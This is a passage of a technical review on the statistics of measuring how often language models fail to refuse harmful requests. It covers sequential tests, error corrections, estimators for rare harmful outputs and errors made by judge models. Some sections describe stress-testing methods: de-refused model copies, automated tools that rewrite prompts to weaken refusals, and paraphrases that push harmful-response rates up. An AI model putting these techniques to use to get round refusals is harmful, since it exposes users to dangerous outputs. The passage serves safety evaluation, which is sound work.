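They also compared 1,000 pairs of models. Their sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. The sequential method could use more questions than the fixed sample, because it could continue to the end of the benchmark when a pair was close. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions.

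Pocock's method relies on a normal approximation, which works for scores in the middle of the scale but is inaccurate for non-refusal rates near zero. Someone evaluating refusals would have to calculate the stopping boundaries from the binomial distribution.

### Many decisions at once

Arviv and colleagues did not correct for the number of pairs they compared. The same problem arises when an evaluator decides about many prompts. If each of 100 prompts has a 5% chance of being falsely cleared, an average of five will be, and the chance of at least one false clearance is 99.4%.

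A list of flagged prompts can be even less reliable than that suggests. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them bad, Wald's test flags about 95 bad prompts and 26 good ones, so about one flag in five is wrong. If only ten prompts are bad, about three in four of the same test's flags are wrong.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of decisions. To keep the chance of any false clearance among 1,000 prompts below 5%, the evaluator tests each prompt at β = 0.005%. This takes only about 3.3 times as many samples. Clearing a prompt requires 241 straight refusals instead of 73, and the average for a good prompt rises from about 115 samples to about 385.

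The evaluator doesn't have to divide the error equally among prompts. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give a larger share to comparisons that need more samples to settle. With quicksort, a standard sorting method, this cut the percentage of comparisons used from 12–30% to 7–22%, while agreement with the preference data stayed similar. For refusals, an evaluator might give a prompt about song lyrics a larger share of the error than one about nerve agents. The evaluator has to fix these shares before testing the prompts.

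Many evaluators can tolerate a few wrong decisions on the list, so they can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of decisions on the list that are wrong. Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure keeps this rate at or below δ using e-values, the values that e-processes have when sampling stops. To clear prompts, the evaluator computes an e-value for each one against the hypothesis that its rate is 5% or more, and sorts the K prompts from the largest e-value to the smallest. They then find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kδ), and clear the first k prompts.

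The proof starts with the k prompts that the procedure clears. Each has an e-value e of at least K/(kδ), so 1/k is at most δe/K. Each false clearance adds 1/k, and so at most δe/K, to the share of clearances that are wrong. The expected value of e is at most 1 for a bad prompt, so even K bad prompts add at most δ to the expected share. This holds even if the results for different prompts depend on each other.

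For 1,000 prompts of which the evaluator clears 900, the remedies compare as follows:

| Guarantee | e-value needed | Straight refusals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% error for each prompt separately | 20 | 73 |
| On average, at most 5% of clearances are wrong | 22 | 76 |
| On average, at most 0.5% of clearances are wrong | 222 | 132 |
| At most a 5% chance of any wrong clearance | 20,000 | 241 |

When most prompts are good, controlling the false discovery rate at 5% takes almost no extra samples, but it allows an average of 45 bad prompts among the 900 cleared. That may be fine for prompts about song lyrics, but for prompts about weapons the evaluator should choose a much lower rate or use the Bonferroni correction.

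Controlling the false discovery rate is more useful for flags, because they are fewer and a wrong flag only causes unnecessary work. If the evaluator flags 100 of the 1,000 prompts, each flag needs an e-value of 200. Ignoring overshoot, a prompt with a 5% rate reaches that after about 130 samples on average, compared with about 73 without correction and 240 with Bonferroni.

These corrections matter when someone will act on the specific prompts listed as weak. An evaluator who reports only an average doesn't need any of them, because an average is a single estimate. Neither does one who reports only the expected number of weak prompts, as Longjohn and colleagues do.

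### What evaluators report now

Developers' summaries mostly describe averages. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 maintained high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, and that its rate of needless refusal was among the lowest of any recent model. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to such requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Safety instructions on claude.ai improved both models' handling of harmful requests, so a rate measured without those instructions doesn't describe how the models respond to users there.

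According to Longjohn and colleagues, evaluators often report results from greedy decoding or from a single response per prompt. Researchers who study repeated sampling collect more. *BioTIER* used ten responses per prompt, and Larsen's study used 20.

A developer with 1,000 prompts could run each one a second time and publish how many got two non-refusals. This would begin to show whether the failures are spread thinly across many prompts or concentrated in a few.

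## How many samples does it take when harmful outputs are very rare?

To show that a harmful-output rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million harmless responses in a row, and a sequential test can't reduce that number. Several newer methods estimate such rates from about a thousand samples, using the model's internal probabilities, a second model that produces harmful outputs more often, or results from many other prompts. None can yet show, at a stated error level, that the rate for a single prompt is that low.

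### How small risks add up

When the harmful-output rate is small, the chance of at least one harmful output depends only on the rate multiplied by the number of responses. A rate of one in a million over a million responses therefore gives the same 63% chance as a rate of 1% over 100 responses.

Popular models produce far more responses than that. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If every message had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, ChatGPT would produce about 2,500 harmful outputs a day. Most messages are ordinary requests with much lower rates, but if only one message in 1,000 had that chance, it would still produce two or three on an average day. To keep the daily chance of any harmful output below 5%, the rate for those messages would have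 to be about one in 50 million.

### What plain sampling costs

The zero-failure bound of about 3/n gives the number of harmless responses needed to rule out a rate. Estimating the rate takes more. For a standard error of 10% of the rate itself, the evaluator needs about 100/p samples:

| Rate | Harmless responses in a row to rule it out, 95% confidence | Samples to estimate it with a 10% standard error |
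|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| One in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 100 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 100 billion |

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the same figure of 100 billion samples for a rate of one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. That seems too strict for one in 100,000. At one cent per sample, ruling out that rate costs about $3,000 per prompt, which a large developer could pay for a few important prompts. Ruling out one in a million costs $30,000 per prompt, or about $9.4 million for the 313 prompts in Angell and colleagues' study.

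Sequential tests don't help much, because each harmless response provides almost no evidence when harmful ones are this rare. Even a gambler who bets that the rate is zero needs the full three million responses to rule out a rate of one in a million. Wald's test of one in a million against five in a million needs about 736,000 harmless responses in a row, compared with 72 in the running example. Stopping early saves many samples only when the model's harmful rate is far above the limit.

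Published evaluations are usually much smaller. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention one that found no cases of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. The 95% upper bound on the rate of that misbehaviour is about one in 930.

### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the rate. Their software explores part of the tree of all possible responses, in which each branch adds one token and has a probability that the software can calculate. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the software adds that branch's probability to a running total and doesn't explore it further. Unexplored branches could only increase the total, so the total can't exceed the true rate.

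This bound is certain to hold if the judge is right and a response that has become harmful stays harmful. The software chooses which branches to explore by combining their probabilities with signs of harm in the model's internal activity. A poor choice makes the bound less useful but doesn't invalidate it.

Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a request about explosives at temperature 1.0 and tested plain sampling and a tree search, allowing each 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful responses, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for their rate ran from 0 to 5.2%. The tree search gave a lower bound of about four in ten million. Even with the two results combined, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

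For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, a similar request gave a lower bound of about two in 100 trillion on the rate of harmful responses. If that were the true rate and all 2.5 billion daily messages were this prompt, a harmful response would appear about once in 50 years. The true rate could be much higher, because this is only a lower bound.

The method can therefore show that a prompt is over the limit, if the lower bound exceeds it, but can't show that a prompt is under the limit. Nazeri and colleagues argue that the model can't be certified as safe because they found harmful responses. That sets the limit at zero, which hardly any model could meet when its responses are sampled randomly. The softmax gives every token some probability, so every possible response has a non-zero probability unless a setting such as top-p removes tokens.

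In principle, the evaluator could get an upper bound on the probability of a harmful output by adding up the probabilities of distinct harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. But to show that a harmful output has at most a one-in-a-million chance, they would have to find harmless responses that together make up 99.9999% of the probability. This is infeasible at ordinary sampling temperatures because a model can word a refusal in so many ways.

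### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling draws responses from a substitute model that produces harmful outputs more often, then corrects for the difference. Each response gets a weight:

w = (its probability under the tested model) / (its probability under the substitute)

The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses, divided by the number of responses drawn. Suppose the tested model gives a particular harmful response with probability one in a million, and the substitute gives it 10% of the time. The response's weight is 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. About 100 of 1,000 draws will be this response, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need 100 million draws to match it.

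Angell and colleagues used a copy of the tested model that they had altered to refuse less often. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate harmful response rates around one in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per prompt and left out prompts for which those samples contained no harmful response. A prompt with a rate of one in 10,000 would be left out 37% of the time. The comparison therefore can't confirm estimates far below that rate, and some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

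The method can fail badly if the substitute rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the tested model gives. Suppose the tested model has two kinds:

| Kind | Rate under the tested model | Rate under the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| B | 9 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

In 1,000 draws from the substitute, the evaluator will almost certainly see only kind A and estimate a rate of one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate. If kind A is a single response, all the weights are equal, so the estimate looks very precise. About once in 1,000 such experiments, a response of kind B turns up with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate is then about 900 times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over many experiments up to the true rate.

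Reichherzer and colleagues observed this with security mistakes in code written by Qwen3-8B. For one task, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, while two versions of importance sampling gave estimates that were 1.3% and 1.6% of that rate. The 95% interval for the first version's estimate ran from 0.8% to 2% of the directly measured rate. The substitute produced none of the 21 faulty programs that direct sampling found. On tasks where the substitute produced at least 90% of the known failures, importance sampling was the most accurate method.

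Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, can't detect kinds of failure that never appear in the sample. Their method trains the substitute with a score that rewards progress towards the event and penalises moving too far from the original model. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is counted. Each event was the appearance of a chosen token in the output of one of two small models, which made it possible to verify the true rates. Even so, with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. Yang and colleagues didn't test the method on harmful requests, for which a suitable training score may be harder to find.

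No substitute can remove this weakness entirely. The tested model always has some set of possible responses, with a total probability of about one in a million, that the substitute produces no more often than the tested model does. If those responses were the harmful ones, the evaluator would still need about three million draws to rule them out. Importance sampling therefore saves samples only when the substitute fails in roughly the same ways as the tested model.

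Liu, Didier and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which draws responses from the tested model itself rather than a substitute. The method starts many responses with equal weights and pauses them at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then generates about the same number of continuations from each group and divides the group's total weight among them. The sum of the harmful responses' final weights is an unbiased estimate of the probability of a harmful response, even if the grouping is poor.

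They tested it on a small story-writing model with a toxic-output rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but sorting by a toxicity score alone made the method less than half as efficient. Angell and colleagues' method was also worse than plain sampling here, at 0.62 times the efficiency by the same calculation. These rankings are uncertain because results varied widely across the 40 runs. The reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its standard error is 28% of the rate.

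Sorting stored samples using the model's internal activity has a clearer advantage over importance sampling when the definition of harm is broadened after the sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, which raised the rate of outputs counted as toxic more than sixfold. Their sorted samples gave estimates within about 2% of the reference. Importance sampling gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because the substitute had been tuned to the old definition.

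### Extrapolating from settings where failures are common

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the tested model with a version of it that no longer refuses. Each token's logit in the blend is t times its logit in the tested model plus (1 − t) times its logit in the other version. They measure how often blends with different values of t comply with a harmful request, and find that once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as t increases. They extend the line to t = 1 to estimate how often the tested model complies.

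Suppose compliance is 30% at t = 0.5 and 3% at t = 0.6. Compliance falls tenfold for every step of 0.1, so the line predicts three in a million at t = 1. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the slope. If the true slope is 10% less steep, the true rate is about three times as high as the estimate.

The "30 times fewer" in the title refers to sorting prompts, not to the accuracy of the estimated rates. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. They tested how well each method separated the prompts the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. A method can do this well even if all its estimates are ten times too high. Their method also beat importance sampling, but they used the non-refusing version directly as the substitute, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

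Reichherzer and colleagues tested the accuracy of the rates. They compare a model before and after extra training meant to prevent a failure, then reverse the effect of that training until the failure is common. Their method, ALE, needs only one such setting. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing responses, so

slope of ln P = average slope of ln(probability of a response), over the failing responses

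The evaluator can calculate the right-hand side from the token probabilities of the failures in the sample, which gives the direction of the line without a second measurement. Scanning different settings without labels shows where to take the one labelled sample.

With 1,024 labelled responses per setting, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, some of which were only a few in 100,000. The two worst estimates were five times too high and eight times too low. On the task where importance sampling's estimate was less than 2% of the true rate, ALE's was 31% too high. For the 12 rates measured with longer pieces of code, five of the 95% intervals did not contain the directly measured rate, far more than chance would explain. The intervals account for random sampling but not for error caused by the line not being straight.

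ALE therefore seems useful for making a rough estimate or deciding which prompts to sample more. An evaluator who cleared every model with an estimate just below the limit would sometimes clear one whose true rate was several times the limit. All 41 tests used short coding tasks and versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, so ALE's accuracy for refusals is unknown.

### Predicting when the first unsafe response will come

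Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, this number follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/p. The first unsafe response often comes much sooner than average, with a 10% chance that it comes within about 0.105/p responses. That is about 10 responses when p is 1% and about 105,000 when p is one in a million.

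For each prompt, their method predicts a number that T should reach or exceed with 90% probability. First, a model learns from the wording of many prompts and up to 500 responses to each. The researchers then test its predictions on a separate set of prompts and adjust them until at most about 10% are too high. They must choose how many responses to allow for each of these prompts before seeing any labels, because a choice based on the labels would break the guarantee. After calibration, a prediction for a new prompt requires no responses.

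The test used 99,442 prompts from a toxicity benchmark and about 30 million responses from Llama 3.2 1B. The calibrated predictions held close to 90% of the time at every sampling budget. Without calibration, they were too conservative.

The 90% is an average over prompts, so the predictions could fail for the most dangerous 10%. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking the prompts with the highest predictions and assuming the 90% still applies to them. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. In this experiment, the calibrated predictions were capped below 2,400 responses. Even a correct prediction at the cap would only show that a prompt's rate is below about one in 23,000.

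### Why one average rate misleads

Suppose the average harmful-output rate over a large set of prompts is 1%. If 100 responses each answer a different, randomly chosen prompt, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%, regardless of how the rate varies between prompts. If all 100 responses answer the same randomly chosen prompt, the chance depends heavily on that variation.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The share of prompts with at least one harmful output in N tries is then

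1 − Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a)

With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average rate is 1%, but most prompts have much lower rates and a few have much higher ones:

| Responses to each prompt | Prompts with a harmful output, all rates 1% | Prompts with a harmful output, beta-distributed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
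| 10,000 | 100% | 50% |

Using the average rate for every prompt makes failures look far more widespread than they are. Using each prompt's own observed rate makes them look less widespread than they are. After 100 responses to each prompt, 78% of the prompts in the last column have produced nothing harmful. A forecast that treats their rates as zero predicts that 22% of the prompts will have failed after 1,000 responses, but the true figure is 37%.

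Feng and colleagues' forecast starts from the observed share after n tries and uses the fitted value of a:

share after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share after n tries) · (n/N)^a

They tested it on 159 harmful prompts that automated tools had altered to make refusals less likely, with two models, three tools and two judges. They used 100 tries per prompt to forecast the share of prompts that would get at least one harmful response in 1,000 tries. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for forecasts based on each prompt's observed rate of harmful responses. The ranking of the tools could also change with more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one tool produced fewer harmful responses than another on the first try but had got a harmful response on more prompts by the 15th.

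Harmful responses were common in these tests, with at least 72% of the prompts producing one within 1,000 tries. The forecasts covered only a tenfold increase in the number of tries. For a well-trained model, the result depends on how many prompts have harmful-response rates near zero, and 100 tries can't distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. The formula implies that every prompt eventually produces a harmful response, but this may not happen within any realistic number of tries. Feng and colleagues note that the fitted values apply only to the prompts and procedure used to obtain them.

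Small changes in wording can greatly change the rate of harmful responses. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, and estimated the rate for every version by importance sampling. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from about one in ten million to 28% for the most harmful paraphrase. The lower estimate is too small to verify, but plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates readily produced harmful responses. A tester who saw three million harmless responses to one wording would therefore learn little about how the model responds when another user words the same request differently.

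An evaluator can instead forecast the highest rate of harmful outputs among future prompts. If F is the share of prompts with a rate at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that limit is 1 − F^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their paraphrases and predicted the highest rates among the rest fairly accurately. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a similar approach to predict how risk grows with the number of queries. It suggests building the test set from past usage or a small trial release, since such forecasts assume that future queries resemble earlier ones.

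Most of these methods require the model's weights or token probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually can't access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs only prompts and responses, because it uses a separate model to define a distribution of prompts and looks for rare failures across them. The estimated failure probability depends on that distribution, so it may differ from the rate real users would see.

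## What if the judge errs or the samples are not independent?

If the judge makes mistakes, more samples make the estimated rate more precise but don't correct the error those mistakes cause. An evaluator can correct for it with responses that people have labelled, but at non-refusal rates near 1% this can take as many human labels as estimating the rate from human labels alone. Samples that aren't independent also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Fifty copies of one refusal are no more evidence than one refusal, and an evaluator who counts them as 50 will clear models that should be flagged.

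### How judge errors change the observed rate

Let f be the share of refusals that the judge labels as non-refusals, and g the share of non-refusals that it labels as refusals. The rate that the evaluator observes is then

p_obs = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − g)p

With g at 10%, this gives:

| Refusals mislabelled (f) | Observed if p = 0% | Observed if p = 1% | Observed if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
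| 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

When a model refuses nearly everything, f matters far more than g because f is the judge's error rate on refusals. More samples bring the observed rate closer to p_obs, not to p. If f is 3% and the model always refuses, 10,000 samples will typically give a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.4%, which excludes the true rate of zero.

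In Wald's test of 1% against 5%, the score drifts towards flagging the model when more than about 2.5% of the labels are non-refusals. If the judge mislabels more than 2.5% of refusals as non-refusals, the score therefore drifts towards a flag even for a model that always refuses. For a model with an acceptable non-refusal rate of 1%, mislabelling about 1.5% of refusals is enough.

At f = 3.1%, the test has a 67% chance of flagging a model that always refuses. The chance is 66% with the fixed plan of 181 samples and 74% with the stricter plan of 344 samples, which was designed to cut both error rates to 1%.

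The judge can also mislabel non-refusals as refusals, which makes a model seem to refuse more often than it does. If the judge misses a fifth of the non-refusals, a model that fails to refuse 5% of the time has a 9% chance of getting 59 refusal labels in a row, instead of 4.8%.

### How often do judges err?

One reading of Larsen's data gives an f of 3.1%. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 responses. Llama labelled 30,453 of them refusals, and Haiku labelled 940 of those (3.1%) compliant. Of the 28,136 responses that Haiku labelled refusals, Llama labelled only six compliant.

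If Llama's labels are right, Haiku mislabels 3.1% of refusals as compliance and will get safe models flagged. If Haiku's labels are right, Llama missed 940 of 2,915 compliant responses (32%) and will get unsafe models cleared. The judges' overall agreement of 89.1% doesn't show which one is right, and Larsen had no human labels to compare with.

Jordan checked the judges against a person, who labelled 100 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and their shared verdict matched the person's on 81. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges saw a refusal or partial answer where the person saw compliance. Jordan deliberately chose responses that were likely to confuse a judge, so the error rate is probably lower on ordinary responses. Errors in this direction are still worrying for anyone who wants to clear a model, because they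 make it seem to comply less often than it does.

A judge can also label the same text differently each time it sees it. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model produced exactly the same text in all five greedy runs. Haiku gave that text mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Across all temperatures, its labels differed on 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen. A judge that is consistent on one model's responses may therefore be much less consistent on another's.

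Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same setting in aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't specify a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied 1.0, and verdicts on borderline items flipped between pass and fail in identical runs. On the worst items, up to about half of 20 runs disagreed. Setting the temperature to zero helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped even when Tamba forced the judge to pick the most likely token every time.

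*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that some judges asked to choose the safer of two responses changed their votes at temperature zero. It attributes part of the variation to the software that runs the model, and notes that a changed vote may mean the judge rates the two responses about equally. It recommends running such judges several times and averaging the results.

Taking the majority of three labels works for random errors. If each label has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.26% of the time. It does little for a text that the judge labels either way half the time, and nothing for one that it always gets wrong. Tamba's results also suggest that errors are concentrated on certain items. An average f of 3.1% could mean that the judge is reliable on most prompts and very unreliable on a few. Those few would then be flagged repeatedly while the others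 passed normally.

### Inverting the equation

If the evaluator knows f and g, solving the equation for p removes the bias:

p = (p_obs − f)/(1 − f − g)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language-model judges. With f = 3% and g = 10%, an observed rate of 3.87% gives a corrected rate of (3.87 − 3)/0.87 = 1%.

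The evaluator can also keep the labels as they are and adjust the two rates in the test for the judge's errors. Wald's test then compares 3.87% with 7.35% instead of 1% with 5%. These rates are harder to tell apart, so even when the judge's error rates are known exactly, the average number of samples rises, by Wald's approximation, from 107 to about 250 for a good model and from 64 to about 204 for a bad one.

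The evaluator has to estimate f and g from a calibration set of responses labelled by both people and the judge. Small errors in f have a large effect. If the true f is 3% but the estimate is 2%, the corrected rate in the example is 2.1% instead of 1%. If the estimate is 4%, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating f to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 refusals labelled by people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when 1 − f − g is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

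Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in f and g. Its centre is close to the corrected rate, and its half-width is about 1.96 times

√[ p_obs(1 − p_obs)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² g(1 − g)/m₁ ] / (1 − f − g)

where n is the number of responses labelled only by the judge, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of refusals and non-refusals in the calibration set. More judge labels shrink only the first term. In simulations with a poor judge (error rates of 30% and 10%), 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that took the judge's labels at face value almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error happened to cancel.

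Lee and colleagues also ask when it is better to drop the judge and use the human labels to estimate p directly. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on refusals and non-refusals has to be right more than 99% of the time to be worth using at a true rate of 1%, even if its labels are free and unlimited. At a true rate of 50%, about 85% is enough. The requirement is stricter at 1% because human labels alone already give a precise estimate when nearly every response is a refusal. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between responses, was accurate enough to beat human labels. Recognising a refusal is usually easier than predicting a preference, so a refusal judge has a better chance of reaching 99%.

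### Reusing one calibration set

The judge is much more attractive if one calibration set can serve many prompts or models. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if f and g are the same everywhere. The share of non-refusals can differ between the calibration set and the test, which is useful because non-refusals are so rare. At a rate of 1%, people would have to label about 5,000 random responses to find 50 non-refusals. An evaluator can instead collect them from a model that complies more often.

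For the running example, this suggests having a person check every response that the judge labels as a non-refusal. With f at 3% and a model that always refuses, that means about two checks in 72 responses, and it removes the errors behind most of the false alarms. The checks do not reduce g, but if the judge correctly labels 29 known non-refusals in a row, the evaluator can be 95% confident that g is below 10%. A true rate of 5% then appears as at least 4.5%, so ruling it out takes 66 refusal labels in a row instead of 59. The calibration adds another 5% chance of error, which the evaluator should include in the total.

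The assumption that g is the same for all non-refusals is the weak point. A judge may catch every blatant answer in the calibration set but miss the hedged answers that a well-trained model tends to give. Haiku's self-disagreement differed eightfold between Llama and Qwen, which is a reason to calibrate on the model under test whenever possible.

### Valid tests and their price in human labels

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating a judge's labels as the truth produces too many false positives. It gives formulas for how many human labels to combine with a given number of machine labels. Several recent methods correct for the judge's errors within the test itself.

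In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a fixed number of samples to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. They adjust the limit with the same equation as above, then lower it further to allow for uncertainty in f and g. Their main simulations used a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and the test kept false clearances near 5%.

At a limit of 5%, however, the same numbers can fail badly. Suppose the true rate is exactly 5%, and the judge misses one non-refusal in five but makes no errors on refusals. The 100 human-labelled responses contain about five non-refusals, and the judge catches all of them about 36% of the time. When it does, the method estimates g as zero with no uncertainty and almost certainly clears the model. The method therefore wrongly clears the model about 36% of the time, not 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their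 normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each estimate, so the estimated uncertainty is never zero.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, make no assumption about how good the judge is, and their test stays valid however often the evaluator looks. The gambler from the betting tests normally multiplies their wealth by e(Y) after each response, where Y is the true label. Here the software uses the judge's label Ŷ instead and sends the response to a person with probability π. When the person supplies Y, the multiplier becomes

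e(Ŷ) + [e(Y) − e(Ŷ)]/π

Dividing by π makes up for the responses that nobody checked, so the average multiplier is the same as if people had labelled everything. In one experiment, a test that used the predicted labels without correction gave a false alarm with high confidence, while the corrected test, for which people labelled about 0.5% of the data, did not.

However, a larger bet needs a larger π, or a single correction could make the wealth negative. For the bet that p is 1% at odds set for 5%, people would have to label at least 81% of the responses. With a more cautious bet, π can be 10%, but each refusal then multiplies the wealth by only 1.005. Clearing the model takes about 600 refusals, of which people label about 60.

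That saves nothing over the 59 human labels needed without a judge, and no method can do much better without assuming something about the judge. Such a method has to allow for a judge that labels every response a refusal, in which case only the human labels are informative. A judge can still help when some responses are non-refusals, by explaining part of the variation.

How much a judge helps depends on its accuracy. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that using human labels to correct a judge's errors saves at most half the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence sequences that use three judges to decide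 which responses people should label. On Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. A well-tuned 95% confidence sequence with no judge would need about 900 labels for that width if the rate were 50%, so the judges may have saved very little on that benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues show that sending people only the responses the judge is unsure about can increase the number of labels needed instead of reducing it. If people check 1% of the responses that the judge confidently calls refusals, and one turns out to be a non-refusal, the correction counts it as 100. The gambler has to bet small enough to survive that, even if it never happens. In their experiments on comparing two versions of a model, the usual rule for choosing what to label needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from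 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own rule gives each item a minimum chance of being checked, in proportion to how wrong the judge could be about it.

### When repeated responses are not fresh draws

Suppose a service stores its first response to a prompt and returns the same text whenever the prompt is repeated. A model with a 5% non-refusal rate has a 95% chance of refusing the first time. If it does, every later response is a copy of that refusal, so the evaluator sees only refusals and clears the model. The false clearance probability is therefore 95%, however many times the evaluator repeats the prompt. A KV cache doesn't cause this problem, because the model still samples each response afresh.

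Partial copying wastes fewer samples. If each response has a one-in-four chance of repeating the previous one, the variance of the observed rate is (1 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.67, times as large as it would be with independent responses. An estimate from 181 such responses is therefore about as precise as one from 109 independent responses.

Identical responses don't prove copying, though. In Jordan's main experiment, nine models at their default settings answered each of 60 questions ten times under each of several conditions. For GPT-5.6 sol, 23.3% of the pairs of final responses to the same question under the same condition were identical. The figure was 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and below 0.7% for the other seven models. Jordan considers this consistent with nearly deterministic sampling. Independent draws can also match this often if one answer is much more likely than the others. An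 answer with a probability of 48% would by itself make 23% of pairs identical. The questions asked for a single pick, such as the most complacent advertising agency, so short repeated answers are unsurprising.

Jordan guarded against dependence by treating each question as one unit in the analysis, so repeated answers couldn't make the results look more precise than 60 questions allow. This protects an average over prompts but not a decision about a single prompt, for which the evaluator needs independent samples. The evaluator can make hidden dependence less likely or easier to notice by sending each request in a new conversation, mixing the order of the prompts and spreading the requests over several days.

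Spreading requests out over time matters most at temperature zero, where responses vary only because of rounding. The rounding depends on what other requests the server is handling, so responses generated together may agree with each other more than with those generated the next day. Larsen's temperature-zero runs used one type of graphics processor and a fixed batch size, so the variation on a busy commercial server could be quite different.

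The provider can also replace the model partway through a run. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study didn't refer to a fixed version, so the same name could point to a different model later. Suppose the old version refuses 60 times in a row, and the provider then switches to a version that fails to refuse 5% of the time. Wald's test needs only 12 more refusals to clear the model, and the new version has a 54% chance of refusing 12 times in a row. An evaluator who learns of a change should start a new test. Detecting an unannounced change requires a different kind of test.

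### What each method assumes

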